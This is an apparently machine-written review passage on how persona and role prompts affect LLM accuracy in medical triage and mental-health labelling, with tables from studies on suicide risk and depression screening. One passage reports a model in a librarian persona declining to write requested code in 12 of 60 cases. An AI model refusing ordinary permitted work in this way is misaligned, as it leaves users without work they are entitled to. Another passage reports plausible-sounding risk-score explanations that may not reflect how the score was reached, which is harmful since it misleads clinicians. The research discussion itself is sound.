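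They did report the ratio of over-triage to under-triage errors. HuatuoGPT-72B over-triaged one patient for every 100 it under-triaged as the plain emergency physician (a ratio of 0.01), and one for every seven as the cautious one (0.14). The ratio is hard to interpret alone, because it rises both when a model raises more false alarms and when it misses fewer emergencies. It also depends on the mix of patients, since a group with suspected strokes offers few chances for over-triage.

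The word "cautious" did not reliably make the models more cautious. HuatuoGPT-72B labelled 72% of cases as emergencies with the cautious version and 69% with the bold one, but MedGemma labelled 85% with the cautious version and 87% with the bold one. In three of the five models, both versions led to slightly more emergency labels than the plain physician prompt. The error ratio rose with "cautious" in some models and with "bold" in others.

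One possible reason is that "cautious" is ambiguous. A cautious doctor might send a doubtful case to the emergency department to be safe, or might hesitate to declare an emergency on weak evidence. Anyone who wants a model to avoid under-triage would do better to state that preference directly and then count the errors.

### The scores behind the written label

Before a language model writes the letter of its answer, it computes a probability for each option. Abdullahi and colleagues compared the letter with the highest probability to the letter the model wrote. Their consistency rate is the share of answers in which the two match, excluding answers that a program could not read.

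In HuatuoGPT-72B, the emergency roles raised consistency on emergency cases by about 4 points. Accuracy also rose, so the role probably changed the model's scores as well as its written answers. On routine cases, consistency fell by about 20 points in some of the smaller models, so the role changed one of the two labels more than the other. Roles therefore seem to act at different points in different models.

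The consistency rate can't show which of the two labels changed. The HuatuoGPT models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so some mismatches may arise because the reasoning led to a different conclusion. A clinic that ranked patients by a small model's scores could get a different order of urgency from the one in the model's written answers.

The researchers also used the scores to measure calibration, which is how closely a model's stated or computed confidence matches its accuracy. If a model assigns 90% probability to each of its chosen labels but is right on 70% of them, it is overconfident by 20 points. Expected calibration error is the gap between average confidence and accuracy within each group of answers with similar confidence, averaged across the groups with more weight given to larger ones.

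The emergency roles cut calibration error by up to about 20 points on emergency cases and increased it on routine ones. This may simply reflect the change in accuracy. An overconfident model that becomes right more often is better calibrated even if its confidence stays at 90%. The improvement is useful to anyone deciding which answers to check, but it is not separate evidence that the role improved the model's ability to estimate its own accuracy.

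### What clinicians made of the answers

A second task used 466 patient questions designed to draw out unsafe advice. Three language models ranked the answers and, on average, ranked those from the medical roles higher. But their rankings of individual answers often differed, and two of the three were also among the models in the study.

Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, then compared pairs of answers without knowing which role had produced each answer. They judged 50 pairs on safety and 50 on the quality of triage reasoning. The researchers had chosen pairs on which the three model judges agreed, half in favour of the medical role and half against it.

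On safety, the average agreement between clinicians was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.43), but this figure is based on only 16 answers in which they were at least 50% confident. On reasoning, the clinicians had low confidence in 95.9% of their judgements, so the researchers could not calculate agreement.

Among safety judgements made with at least 50% confidence, the clinicians chose the medical role 77.5% of the time. The model judges had chosen it in only half of the pairs, so if the confident judgements were spread evenly over the pairs, the clinicians must have disagreed with the judges in more than a quarter of them. Abdullahi and colleagues take the clinicians' ratings as support for the model judges, but the ratings are weaker evidence that automated judges can stand in for doctors than that medical roles produce advice that looks safer to doctors.

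### Expert roles on general tasks

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) had already tested roles on general knowledge. It gave open models from four families 2,410 multiple-choice questions in fields such as law, medicine and psychology, and tried 162 roles, from "lawyer" to "mother". No role significantly improved accuracy over having none, and some lowered it. Models were slightly more accurate with roles that matched the subject of the question than with other roles.

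Choosing the best role separately for each question would have raised accuracy greatly. With 162 roles tried on each question, though, at least one is likely to produce the right answer by luck. When Zheng and colleagues tried to predict the best role in advance, their methods often did no better than choosing a role at random.

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reported results more favourable to roles in *Principled Personas*. They tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert roles improved accuracy or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. In the best case, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters improved on 37% of the tasks and got worse on none.

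Roles that another model had written for each question, such as "expert in ancient history", produced significant gains on average. Such a role indicates the topic of the question. Fixed roles for a whole task, such as "expert in psychology", had a positive but non-significant average effect. The usual psychologist sentence resembles the fixed roles because it is the same for every post.

Irrelevant details reduced accuracy more. Telling a model its name or favourite colour lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. That figure overstates the typical effect because it uses the worst of 12 names or six colours on each task, but the average effect was also significantly negative. Larger models were no more resistant to such details.

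Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a short expert role and 66.3% with a long one. In open-ended tasks, expert roles improved scores for writing and extracting information but lowered them for coding and mathematics. A "safety monitor" role raised the share of harmful requests that a model refused from 53.2% to 70.9% on one benchmark. Such an increase in refusals is welcome for harmful requests but would be a problem in a system that labels posts about suicide.

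Expert roles also change the character of longer answers. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 questions with and without expert roles, and another model scored the answers out of five. With the most carefully chosen role, expert depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92 and clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55, so the overall score barely changed. The role helped slightly in medicine (4.39 to 4.46) and psychology (4.39 to 4.45). Most of the questions asked for advice, where structure and warnings are useful, but a bare label contains neither.

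A role sentence may make a model worse at following instructions. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on tasks from real conversations in which users had assigned a role, with and without that role. Each task had requirements a program could check, such as a word count or a fixed ending. The role lowered the success rate on these requirements in every model, including by 17 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 in GPT-5.4 and 30 in Llama 3.3. It raised expert depth by 18 to 20 points in the Qwen models and about 8 in GPT-5.4, but not in Claude. "Answer only yes or no" is easier to follow than most of those requirements, so a role probably reduces compliance less in labelling tasks.

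Two strong recent models responded very differently to the same role. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel and colleagues, 2026) began each programming request with one of three short biographies, two of engineers and one of a librarian. The table shows the average share of tests that the resulting code passed.

| Role | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.97 |
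| Thorough engineer | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Minimalist engineer | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Research librarian | 0.67 | 0.95 |

In the librarian role, Claude began most answers by saying it was not a programmer, and in 12 of 60 cases it wrote no code, although the biography contained nothing about refusing or about code. GPT-5.5 simply wrote the code. Neither engineer role improved the results, but scores without a role were already too high to leave much room for improvement.

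A psychologist role could have a similar side effect in a model that follows roles closely, since real psychologists avoid diagnosing strangers from a single post. None of these experiments tested this.

The best role can also depend on the rest of the prompt. *Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026) tested five open models with 41 personas in 48 combinations of role wording, question format and temperature. The best and worst personas changed with the combination. Of the questions that the largest model (14 billion parameters) answered correctly at least once with a given persona, it answered an average of only 47% correctly in all 48 combinations. Larger models were generally more stable, but a ranking of roles from one prompt format may not hold in another.

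### How a role could change a label

A role may change the base rate that the model uses for each label. Emergency physicians see many emergencies, so a model in that role might label an unclear case an emergency. This explanation fits the triage results, in which the roles increased the number of emergency labels and had opposite effects on emergency and routine cases. Abdullahi and colleagues describe roles as "behavioral priors", meaning tendencies that are present before the model processes the details of a case.

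Hate speech labelling gives some further support. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that labelled 500 social media posts as normal, offensive or hate speech while adopting demographic personas, such as a woman or a Muslim. Most personas improved Mistral Medium's labels, all of them worsened Qwen3's, and GPT-OSS's barely changed. With or without a persona, all three models exaggerated the severity of posts. The best-performing personas also over-flagged least, so at least part of their advantage probably came from a higher threshold for the serious labels.

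These results are indirect evidence, because better discrimination can also change how often a model uses a label. A direct test would add the frequency of emergencies to prompts with and without the role. If the role works by changing the expected rate, stating the rate should remove most of the role's effect. Laubrock's experiment on AI-written text showed that such a statement can move a model's threshold, but it did not involve roles.

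Style is another possible explanation. The evidence for it is strong in long answers, where roles add technical terms and warnings, but a single-letter answer can't vary in style. If the model reasons in writing first, as the HuatuoGPT models do, the role could still change the letter by making that reasoning more guarded.

Hu and colleagues explain the losses on knowledge tests differently, suggesting that a role puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts. Longer roles did more harm, as expected under this explanation, but the researchers did not observe such a mode inside the model. In two models trained heavily on written reasoning, almost any role improved scores on reasoning, coding and science, whether or not it matched the subject. Those gains seem to come from the longer prompt, which is a reason to compare a psychologist role with an irrelevant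 sentence of the same length.

Learned associations have the most direct evidence. During training, a model learns to associate a word such as "physician" with how physicians write and decide. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) traced how one such word affects which answer a model chooses, using multiple-choice questions and three small models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

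Their method compares two prompts that differ in one word of the persona, such as "good student" and "sharp student". The researchers selected questions that the model answered correctly with one persona and incorrectly with the other. They then reran the prompt that had failed, replacing the output of one part of the network with that part's output from the successful run. If this raised the score of the correct answer relative to the other options, that part must carry some of the persona's effect.

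The largest effects came from the first few layers and from the middle attention layers, which pass information between words. Replacing the first layer's output at the position of the persona word had nearly the same effect as replacing it at every position. Poonia and Jain conclude that early layers build a representation of the persona, which later layers use when choosing an answer. This evidence is causal because the researchers changed the internal signal and observed a change in the answer scores. On ordinary questions, however, negative descriptions such as "bad student" lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of only 0.27 percentage points compared with positive ones.

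Personas also change the internal activity of larger models. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told eight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters to respond as an American liberal or conservative. They examined the models' internal activity with probes, simple classifiers that detect a property such as truth or moral acceptability. In their main model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the probes remained accurate on ordinary statements under both personas, except for one that fell from 97% to 88%. On controversial statements, the probes' estimates shifted toward the persona's views. For moral positions that conservatives tend to hold, the typical estimated probability of being acceptable ranged across probes from 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and from 67% to 97% under the conservative one.

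Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found less internal change. They had models play historical figures such as Darwin and probed the models' reactions to claims that people once believed but that are now known to be false. The models identified themselves as the character every time. Internally, however, the old beliefs still registered as false, although less strongly than other false claims on the same topics.

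The two findings are compatible if a role has little effect on answers about settled facts and more on matters of judgement. Labels for stress or suicide risk are closer to matters of judgement, so a psychologist role might change the labels of borderline posts but not clear ones. Neither study tested clinical roles or clinical labels, but researchers could check this prediction on Dreaddit by comparing the role's effect on posts where the workers were unanimous with its effect on posts where they were split.

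## Definitions, examples and training compared with framing

A role sentence names an expert but doesn't explain the labels. Krishnan and colleagues gave large and small models a clinical rubric prompt that defines the labels, and their experiment provides the strongest evidence that such definitions matter. They compared the models with a moderation endpoint, a vendor's ready-made service that scores text for harmful content.

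### Grading suicide risk with a rubric

The researchers collected the 516 posts by hand from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis, during one week in May 2026. A psychiatrist on the team labelled them. He took the names of his four levels from CSSRS-Suicide but wrote his own definitions.

| Level | Posts | Definition in brief | Response it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 127 | No sign of personal risk, such as worry about a friend | Information on where to find help |
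| Ideation | 54 | Hopelessness or a wish not to exist, without a plan | Safety planning and follow-up |
| Behavior | 123 | Active suicidal thoughts with a method or access to means | Prompt evaluation |
| Attempt | 212 | An attempt, a farewell or an imminent plan | Emergency care |

OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns continuous scores for self-harm, so the researchers converted them into the four levels with cut-offs they chose by hand. The next table compares the endpoint with several LLMs and a simple classifier the researchers trained on word frequencies. High-risk F1 counts the upper two levels as high-risk. The last row is a calculation from the number of posts at each level.

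| Method | Macro-F1 | High-risk F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with rubric | 0.562 | 0.836 |
| Claude Fable 5 with rubric | 0.520 | 0.773 |
| GPT-5.5 with rubric | 0.505 | 0.789 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with rubric | 0.498 | 0.855 |
| Trained word-frequency classifier | 0.400 | 0.858 |
| Moderation endpoint | 0.395 | 0.860 |
| Every post labelled "attempt" | 0.146 | 0.787 |

The gap in macro-F1 between Claude Haiku 4.5 and the endpoint is far larger than chance would explain, since their 95% intervals (0.519 to 0.599 and 0.354 to 0.439) do not overlap. The endpoint's main error was rating posts as too severe. It labeled 69 of the 123 "behavior" posts and 21 of the 54 "ideation" posts as "attempt". A crisis team that relied on it would treat many people who need a prompt appointment as emergencies.

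The endpoint still had the highest high-risk F1 of any method. A service that only needs to send posts in the more serious half of the scale to a human reviewer would have gained nothing from the rubric on these posts. But 335 of the 516 posts are high-risk, so a method that flags many posts has a large advantage on this measure. Claude Fable 5 scored below a program that labels every post "attempt", partly because it flagged fewer posts as high-risk, as well as because of any failure to tell the posts apart.

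These results are compatible with the weak effects of role and scene framing. The rubric places someone who is thinking about a method and has the means at hand under "behavior", even if they have done nothing, and someone who has written a farewell under "attempt", even if no attempt has taken place. A model relying only on the ordinary meanings of the words would probably place both posts lower. Telling it that it is a psychiatrist would not help much, because a real psychiatrist would not know these conventions either. The two other psychiatrists who relabelled 20 of the posts to check the labels also worked from the written rubric, and their labels never differed from the original ones by more than one level.

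### What the comparison leaves open

The psychiatrist who labelled the posts wrote the rubric and the prompt before he started labelling, so he could not have adjusted the prompt to fit the labels. But a model that follows the prompt also follows his conventions, so part of its advantage may be agreement with him in particular. Apart from the 20 posts in the check, all the labels depend on his judgement alone. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a second clinical team write its own rubric and label the posts independently.

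The comparison also changes both the system and the prompt. The endpoint is designed to flag content and cannot take a rubric. Its macro-F1 depends partly on the hand-picked cut-offs, which a fitting procedure might have improved. The 0.167-point gap therefore can't measure what the rubric contributed.

The researchers did not run the same LLMs with a prompt that names the scale but defines none of its levels, so their results cannot isolate the rubric's effect. They mention a companion study that includes such a prompt on a different set of posts, but they do not name the study, and a search did not find it.

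Kim and colleagues tested something close to the missing condition. Their "clear" instruction, which mentioned a suicide severity scale without defining its levels, raised GPT-4o's macro-F1 on CSSRS-Suicide by 16 points. Naming the scale may therefore provide much of a rubric's benefit, at least for a model that was otherwise given only a list of labels.

The rubric prompt is also a hybrid framing. It opens with "You are a clinical suicide risk assessment specialist" and refers to "a social media post". Four short phrases, each with its correct level, follow the definitions and serve as examples. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), a test of how trustworthy LLMs are in mental health, similarly combines an expert role, a description of the Reddit forums and definitions of the levels in its prompt for grading suicide risk. Neither experiment can show whether the role or the scene adds anything to the definitions.

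Krishnan and colleagues varied the prompt for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its macro-F1 was 0.508 with the standard rubric, 0.512 with added advice on signs of urgency and protective factors, and 0.526 with an added instruction to choose the higher level when in doubt. They conclude that the framing is "robust to paraphrase", but none of the prompts paraphrases the rubric. All three contain it word for word, and two add a paragraph.

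The instruction to choose the higher level visibly shifted the alarm threshold, raising high-risk F1 from 0.776 to 0.818. Unlike "psychologist" or "cautious", it explicitly states which of two kinds of error is preferable. Gemini still put only 94 of the 212 "attempt" posts at the right level.

### The endpoint on short statements

The researchers also tested the methods on 405 single sentences written by a clinician, ranging from cheerful remarks to statements of intent. The LLMs did better on these than on the Reddit posts, with high-risk F1 scores between 0.84 and 0.93. The endpoint's high-risk F1 score fell from 0.86 to 0.43 with one set of cut-offs and to 0.40 with the other.

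Krishnan and colleagues attribute the endpoint's fall to exaggeration of the less serious statements, but it must also have missed high-risk ones. Of the 405 sentences, 135 are high-risk, so flagging every sentence would give an F1 of 0.50, and false alarms alone could not push the score below that. The endpoint scored 0.43. Its accuracy of 50.6% limits how many false alarms it can have raised, so to score that low it must have missed at least 60 of the 135 high-risk statements.

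One likely reason is that the researchers set the cut-offs using scores from long Reddit posts, and short sentences may receive lower scores. A platform that checked the endpoint only on forum posts would not have found this problem before using it on chat messages.

Step-by-step reasoning lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on the Reddit posts from 59.1% to 45.0% but raised it on the short statements from 72.1% to 76.5%. The rubric was the same in both cases, so even a well-defined prompt needs testing on the kind of text it will be used on.

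### A better F1 with more missed posts

Qi and colleagues tested definitions and examples on the same models they had used to compare framings, so the effects can be compared without a change of model. For suicide risk, they added definitions with typical cases, 12 or 30 labelled posts per class, or both to the prompt. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 999 posts and trained two older kinds of classifier, BERT and LSAN, on the same data.

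GPT-4's best few-shot prompt contained definitions, 60 labelled posts and hybrid framing. Its high-risk F1 was 75.8%, up from the best zero-shot score of 73.4%, and the paper reports the gain as statistically significant. The next table gives the error counts for these scores, calculated like the zero-shot counts from the published recall, precision and accuracy.

| Method | High-risk F1 (%) | Missed (of 124) | False alarms (of 126) |
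|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, scene only | 73.4 | 3 | 85 |
| GPT-4, best few-shot prompt | 75.8 | 22 | 44 |
| GPT-3.5, role only | 68.6 | 5 | 104 |
| GPT-3.5, best few-shot prompt | 68.7 | 23 | 69 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned, hybrid | 78.5 | 33 | 8–17 |
| LSAN, trained | 80.5 | 16 | 27–37 |
| BERT, trained | 82.8 | 28 | 4–13 |

(For the trained models, the published accuracy and precision imply different numbers of false alarms, so the table gives a range.)

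With the few-shot prompt, GPT-4's F1 was 2.4 points higher than with the scene prompt, but it missed seven times as many high-risk posts. For each additional miss, it raised about 2.2 fewer false alarms. The few-shot prompt is the better choice only if missing someone at high risk is less than about 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm, which few crisis services would accept. If a miss counted as much as five false alarms, the scene prompt's errors would total about 100 and the few-shot prompt's about 152.

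GPT-3.5 is an even clearer case, because its F1 was nearly the same with both prompts (68.6% and 68.7%), yet it missed 18 more high-risk posts with the few-shot prompt.

The definitions and examples mostly made the models more selective, without making them better at telling the posts apart. With the role alone, both models flagged most of the posts. GPT-3.5's criterion, which is higher when a model flags posts less readily, rose from −1.36 with the role alone to −0.51 with its best few-shot prompt. Its d′, which measures how well a model tells the posts apart, was 0.82 with the role alone and 0.78 with the few-shot prompt. GPT-4's criterion rose from −1.21 to −0.28, and its d′ went from 1.53 to 1.33, a difference within the margin of error.

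ChatGLM2-6B, by contrast, flagged too few posts. Definitions, 24 examples and hybrid framing raised its high-risk F1 by 11 points over the best zero-shot prompt but lowered its accuracy from 61.2% to 60.6%. It caught 34 more high-risk posts and wrongly flagged 35 more low-risk ones. Half of the examples were high-risk and half were low-risk, which may have pushed the share of posts each model flagged towards one half.

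The definitions seem to account for much of GPT-4's increased caution about flagging posts. With 24 examples and the scene sentence, GPT-4 missed 7 posts and raised 76 false alarms. When the researchers added definitions and typical cases to that prompt, it missed 23 and raised 54. Adding the psychologist role instead of the definitions also increased the misses, from 7 to 20, but removed only about 5 false alarms. In the zero-shot test, the role had made GPT-4 slightly more likely to flag posts, so its effect reversed once the prompt contained examples. Qi and colleagues drew the examples at random, and a different draw may partly explain the reversal.

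GPT-4's best few-shot prompt had an F1 of 82.9% at a temperature of 0.1, about the same as BERT's average, but 69.6% at 0.9. A clinic would normally use a low temperature, so the prompt's average F1 understates how well it could do. The paper does not give recall at each temperature, so it is unclear whether the better score came with fewer missed cases.

### What fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning made GPT-3.5 a better classifier, raising its d′ from 0.82 to between 1.7 and 2.2, depending on which count of false alarms is right. After fine-tuning, framing made almost no difference to the model's F1, which was 77.7% for the role, 77.9% for the scene and 78.5% for the hybrid. The model had already learned what its users mean by "high risk" from 999 labelled posts, so framing had little to add.

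But fine-tuning made the model much less likely to flag posts as high-risk. With its best framing, the fine-tuned model missed 33 high-risk posts, compared with 5 for the zero-shot version.

Lowering the fine-tuned model's threshold could avoid this loss. Under the signal detection model, a threshold low enough to miss only 5 posts would produce about 45 to 65 false alarms, compared with 104 for the zero-shot version. Developers can do this by giving misses more weight in training, or by flagging every post for which the model's probability of "high risk" exceeds a chosen value. Qi and colleagues compared only the final labels.

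The choice of threshold still deserves attention after training, as the two older classifiers show. BERT had a higher F1 than LSAN (82.8% against 80.5%) but missed 28 high-risk posts, while LSAN missed 16. A service that chose between them by F1 would therefore miss more high-risk posts.

Training also needs enough labelled text. Krishnan and colleagues had only about 410 training posts for each round of their test. The word-frequency classifier never assigned the label "ideation", for which it had about 43 examples. Their best trained model, built on a version of BERT that had already learned from mental health posts, reached a macro-F1 of 0.487, and most of the LLMs with the rubric did better. (The paper says that all of them did, but its own results put one, Gemma 3n, lower at 0.456.)

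### Definitions and training for cognitive distortions

Definitions had a much better effect on the cognitive distortion task. Adding definitions and typical cases to the basic prompt raised GPT-4's micro-F1 from 26.6% to 40.4%, whereas no role, scene or hybrid sentence had raised it. The share of its reported distortions that were correct rose from 17% to 31%, while the share of marked distortions it found fell only from 60% to 57%, so the improvement was not merely a trade of one kind of error for another.

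The label names probably explain the difference between the tasks. "High suicide risk" is ordinary language that a model can interpret fairly well without a definition. "Mental filter" and "disqualifying the positive" are technical terms with overlapping meanings, so a definition gives the model information that the name lacks. For suicide risk, adding definitions without labelled posts changed the high-risk F1 of GPT-3.5 and GLM-130B by less than 2 points.

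Framing did not help once GPT-4 had the definitions. Adding the role and scene lowered its score from 40.4% to 39.0%. The score also fell from 39.2% to 37.3% when the prompt had two examples per category, and from 38.3% to 34.0% when it had five. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the persona likewise stopped helping GPT-4o on suicide risk when the prompt contained a proper instruction.

The gap to a trained classifier remained large.

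| Method | Best micro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt (GLM-4, role) | 28.6 |
| Few-shot prompt (GLM-4, definitions, two examples per category, hybrid) | 44.6 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (hybrid) | 72.2 |
| Trained BERT | 76.1 |

Even the best few-shot score is hardly better, and may be worse, than the 42% or 53% from giving every post the most common label. The examples may be part of the reason. A prompt with two posts per category shows "emotional reasoning" as often as "labeling and mislabeling", which actually occurs over a hundred times as often. BERT, by contrast, learned from 2,725 training posts in which the categories had their real frequencies. Adding more examples in equal numbers would not correct this, and GLM-4 did worse with five per category than with two.

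### Whether newer models have closed the gap

A search found no test of a 2026 model on the same Chinese distortion posts, so it is unknown whether current models have closed the gap. The best evidence from 2026 comes from related tasks, and most of it concerns older models.

*Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection* (Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 11 open models found mentions of psychiatric concepts, such as guilt or delusions, in Spanish notes from a Colombian hospital. Depending on the model, macro-F1 was 0.2 to 0.6 without examples, 0.2 to 0.74 with up to five example phrases for each concept, and 0.75 to 0.86 after fine-tuning. The weakest fine-tuned model therefore beat the best prompted one. On notes from a second hospital, macro-F1 fell by 0.02 to 0.16 for most of the fine-tuned models. The newest of the 11 models dates from January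 2025, so this experiment also doesn't show how well the strongest current models would do with a good prompt.

Trained models can also do poorly at classifying cognitive distortions. In *Exploring Profiles of Cognitive Distortions Associated with Mental Health Disorders* (2026), trained BERT-type models had a macro-F1 of 0.25 to 0.29 on the texts used for development but only 0.07 to 0.08 on new ones. One possible cause, according to the paper, is that the researchers tuned the thresholds for flagging a distortion on the development texts. The same two models did much better at the simpler task of detecting whether a text contained any distortion, with F1 scores of 0.56 and 0.75.

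Detailed definitions may be enough for some purposes. *Validating the architecture of cognitive distortions in Russian discourse using artificial intelligence* (2026) reports on two models from 2024 that labelled Russian texts from definitions, without examples. The prompt told them to report a distortion only if they could quote the words that expressed it, a rule meant to stop the over-reporting that GPT-4 showed in Chinese. Their labels for 1,000 texts agreed with a clinical psychologist's with a kappa of 0.73. The experiment didn't test prompts without definitions or without the quotation rule, so it's unclear which of them mattered.

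Such comparisons also depend on how well annotators agree on the labels. *Interpretable Recognition of Cognitive Distortions in Natural Language Texts* (2025) cites a widely used English dataset in which two annotators chose the same main distortion in only 33.7% of about 730 cases. No classifier can match such labels closely, however good its prompt or training. The Chinese annotators agreed far better, which is one reason BERT could reach 76% on their labels.

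Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2026), in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, propose replacing unreliable human labels with labels from an LLM. GPT-4's labels agreed across repeated runs with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.78, and models trained on them scored higher than models trained on human labels. But consistent labels are easier to learn, so the higher scores do not show that GPT-4's labels were closer to good clinical judgement.

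### Meaning, threshold or neither

Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, compared a role with a rule about the labels in a single experiment. He had 11 open models, with up to 21 billion parameters, rate 189 interviews on the PHQ-8, an eight-question questionnaire about depression symptoms on which a total of 10 or more counts as a positive screen. He varied the wording, the answer format and other choices to produce 880 versions of the rating procedure.

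One wording described the model as an experienced psychiatrist and changed nothing else of substance. It altered a median of 7% of screening decisions compared with the questionnaire's own wording, the least of any wording tested. Another told the model to count a symptom as absent unless the person had explicitly reported it, which altered 21% of decisions and lowered the typical share of people flagged by 27 percentage points. Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", altered 20%.

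The rule mainly moved the threshold. When Lin made every version select the same number of people, so that only their ranking mattered, the rule changed 14% of the decisions and the psychiatrist wording changed 8%. *ADAPTS* (2026), a study of LLM ratings of depression and anxiety interviews, similarly found that the models already ranked patients much as experts did but scored them too high or too low overall. Adding explicit clinical conventions to the prompt brought the scores closer to the experts'.

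Giving a model a role thus does not define the labels or set a dependable threshold. Definitions explain the labels when their names are obscure or unconventional, but otherwise may do little except make the model stricter. A direct instruction, such as choosing the higher level when in doubt, moves the threshold in a known direction, but only testing can show how far. Fine-tuning can teach the model both the meaning of the labels and a threshold, but that threshold may be wrong for a crisis service.

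Researchers can also use labelled examples to set the threshold outside the prompt. Lin used 40 interviews with known questionnaire scores to choose a new cut-off for each version of the procedure that ranked people reasonably well. When he set the cut-offs so that the share of people flagged matched the share of the 40 who had screened positive, average accuracy on the remaining interviews rose from 61% to 75%, and the chance that two versions disagreed about a person fell from 40% to 20%.

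Another recalibration method reduced disagreement further, to 16%, but the typical version then caught only 42% of the people who screened positive. When Lin instead chose the strictest cut-off that caught at least 80% of the positives among the 40, the versions caught 78% of the positives in the remaining interviews and disagreed about 27% of people.

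## Audits of framing in psychiatric scoring and chatbot safety

Benchmark experiments compare a model's labels with an answer key, and the labels do not affect the people who wrote the posts. In a hospital or a chatbot, a model's output can determine whether someone gets a bed, a hotline number or no help. Few studies of such systems test a role or scene sentence on its own, but several have varied the text around a person's information and found failures that would not show up in an accuracy score.

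### Hospitalisation scores and irrelevant details

Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, had four models score patients' risk of psychiatric hospitalisation. They generated 50 fictional patients with 15 features each, including age, diagnosis, hours of sleep and a depression rating. They added as many as 50 details that should not matter, such as eye colour or a liking for chocolate, in random batches of five. They used the same profiles in four prompts.

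| Prompt | Key wording or emphasis |
|---|---|
| Neutral | "Assign a numerical risk score" |
| Logical | A formal approach that reflects causal relationships |
| Human impact | Personal consequences and vulnerability |
| Clinical judgement | "Acting as a clinical expert professional" |

The clinical judgement prompt resembles role framing, but it does not isolate the effect of a role. Unlike the neutral prompt, both it and the logical prompt also require the contributions of individual features to add up exactly to the score.

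Each model scored every version of every profile five times with each prompt, for a total of 44,000 scores. Panda and colleagues averaged the five scores and calculated instability:

instability = |average score with the added details − average score without them|

If adding ten irrelevant details moves a patient's average score from 4.0 to either 4.6 or 3.4, the instability is 0.6. The next table shows whether instability grew with the number of details. "Weak" marks a result with p below 0.05 that misses the stricter threshold of about 0.004, which the researchers set because they ran many tests.

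| Model | Neutral | Logical | Human impact | Clinical judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | No | No | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | No | Weak | No |

Panda and colleagues describe the effect as significant "across all models and prompts", but only eight of the 16 combinations pass their own threshold.

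Instability was lowest on average with the clinical judgement prompt and highest with the logical one, but the difference between the clinical judgement and neutral prompts did not pass the threshold in any model. There is therefore little reason to expect an expert role to protect a score from irrelevant details. The logical prompt had clearer effects, which varied by model. In Gemini it changed the overall level of instability, and in Claude and GPT-4o mini it changed how instability developed as details accumulated. In Llama neither change passed the threshold.

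Some instability would appear even if the added details had no effect, because two averages of five randomly varying scores rarely match exactly and the formula counts every gap as positive. If single scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, chance alone produces an average instability of about 0.5. The researchers could have measured this chance instability by scoring the unchanged profiles a second time, but they did not. Chance instability also casts doubt on their finding that the first batch of details caused the largest jump. Instability is zero by definition before that batch, so the jump includes all of the random variation. The tests in the table largely avoid this problem because they compare later batches with the first.

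The profiles have no correct scores, and a model that gave every patient the same score would be perfectly stable. Some of the "irrelevant" details, such as exercise and relationship status, could reasonably affect a psychiatrist's view. The 15 relevant features include nothing about suicidal thoughts, past attempts or past admissions, so the models had very little information to base a score on.

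The models also explained their scores. In one answer, a model added 0.5 to a patient's risk score for having a driving licence, citing a "potential barrier to accessing care", which would make more sense for someone without a licence. Other answers lowered the score for donating blood or being bilingual. Panda and colleagues point out that such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its score. A busy clinician might still find them convincing.

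### Labels and instructions in chatbot replies

A chatbot may detect that someone is suicidal and still reply badly. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding a label to a post improves the reply. They gave eight models 1,504 posts from r/SuicideWatch, 1,500 posts from a self-harm detection dataset and 243 posts about self-harm from X. Each model received the posts alone, with a label, with a protocol for replying, and with both.

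For the Reddit posts, the label was a list of themes that a classifier had detected, such as loneliness or feeling like a burden. For the other posts, it was a human annotation of self-harm. The protocol, which the researchers wrote with clinicians, has three levels of concern, each with its own instructions. At the crisis level, the model should express concern, acknowledge the person's distress, give emergency and crisis line numbers, encourage contact with someone they trust and ask whether they are safe. When the prompt contains no label, the model chooses the level itself.

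Another model, GPT-5-nano, judged the replies blind to the model and condition that had produced them. It recorded refusals and checked for 29 possible flaws, including inattention, stigma and false information. For the Reddit posts, the table gives the percentage of replies with at least one flaw, which Goel and colleagues call response risk.

| Model | Post alone | Label | Protocol | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
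| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 63.9 | 62.6 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.5 | 71.8 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
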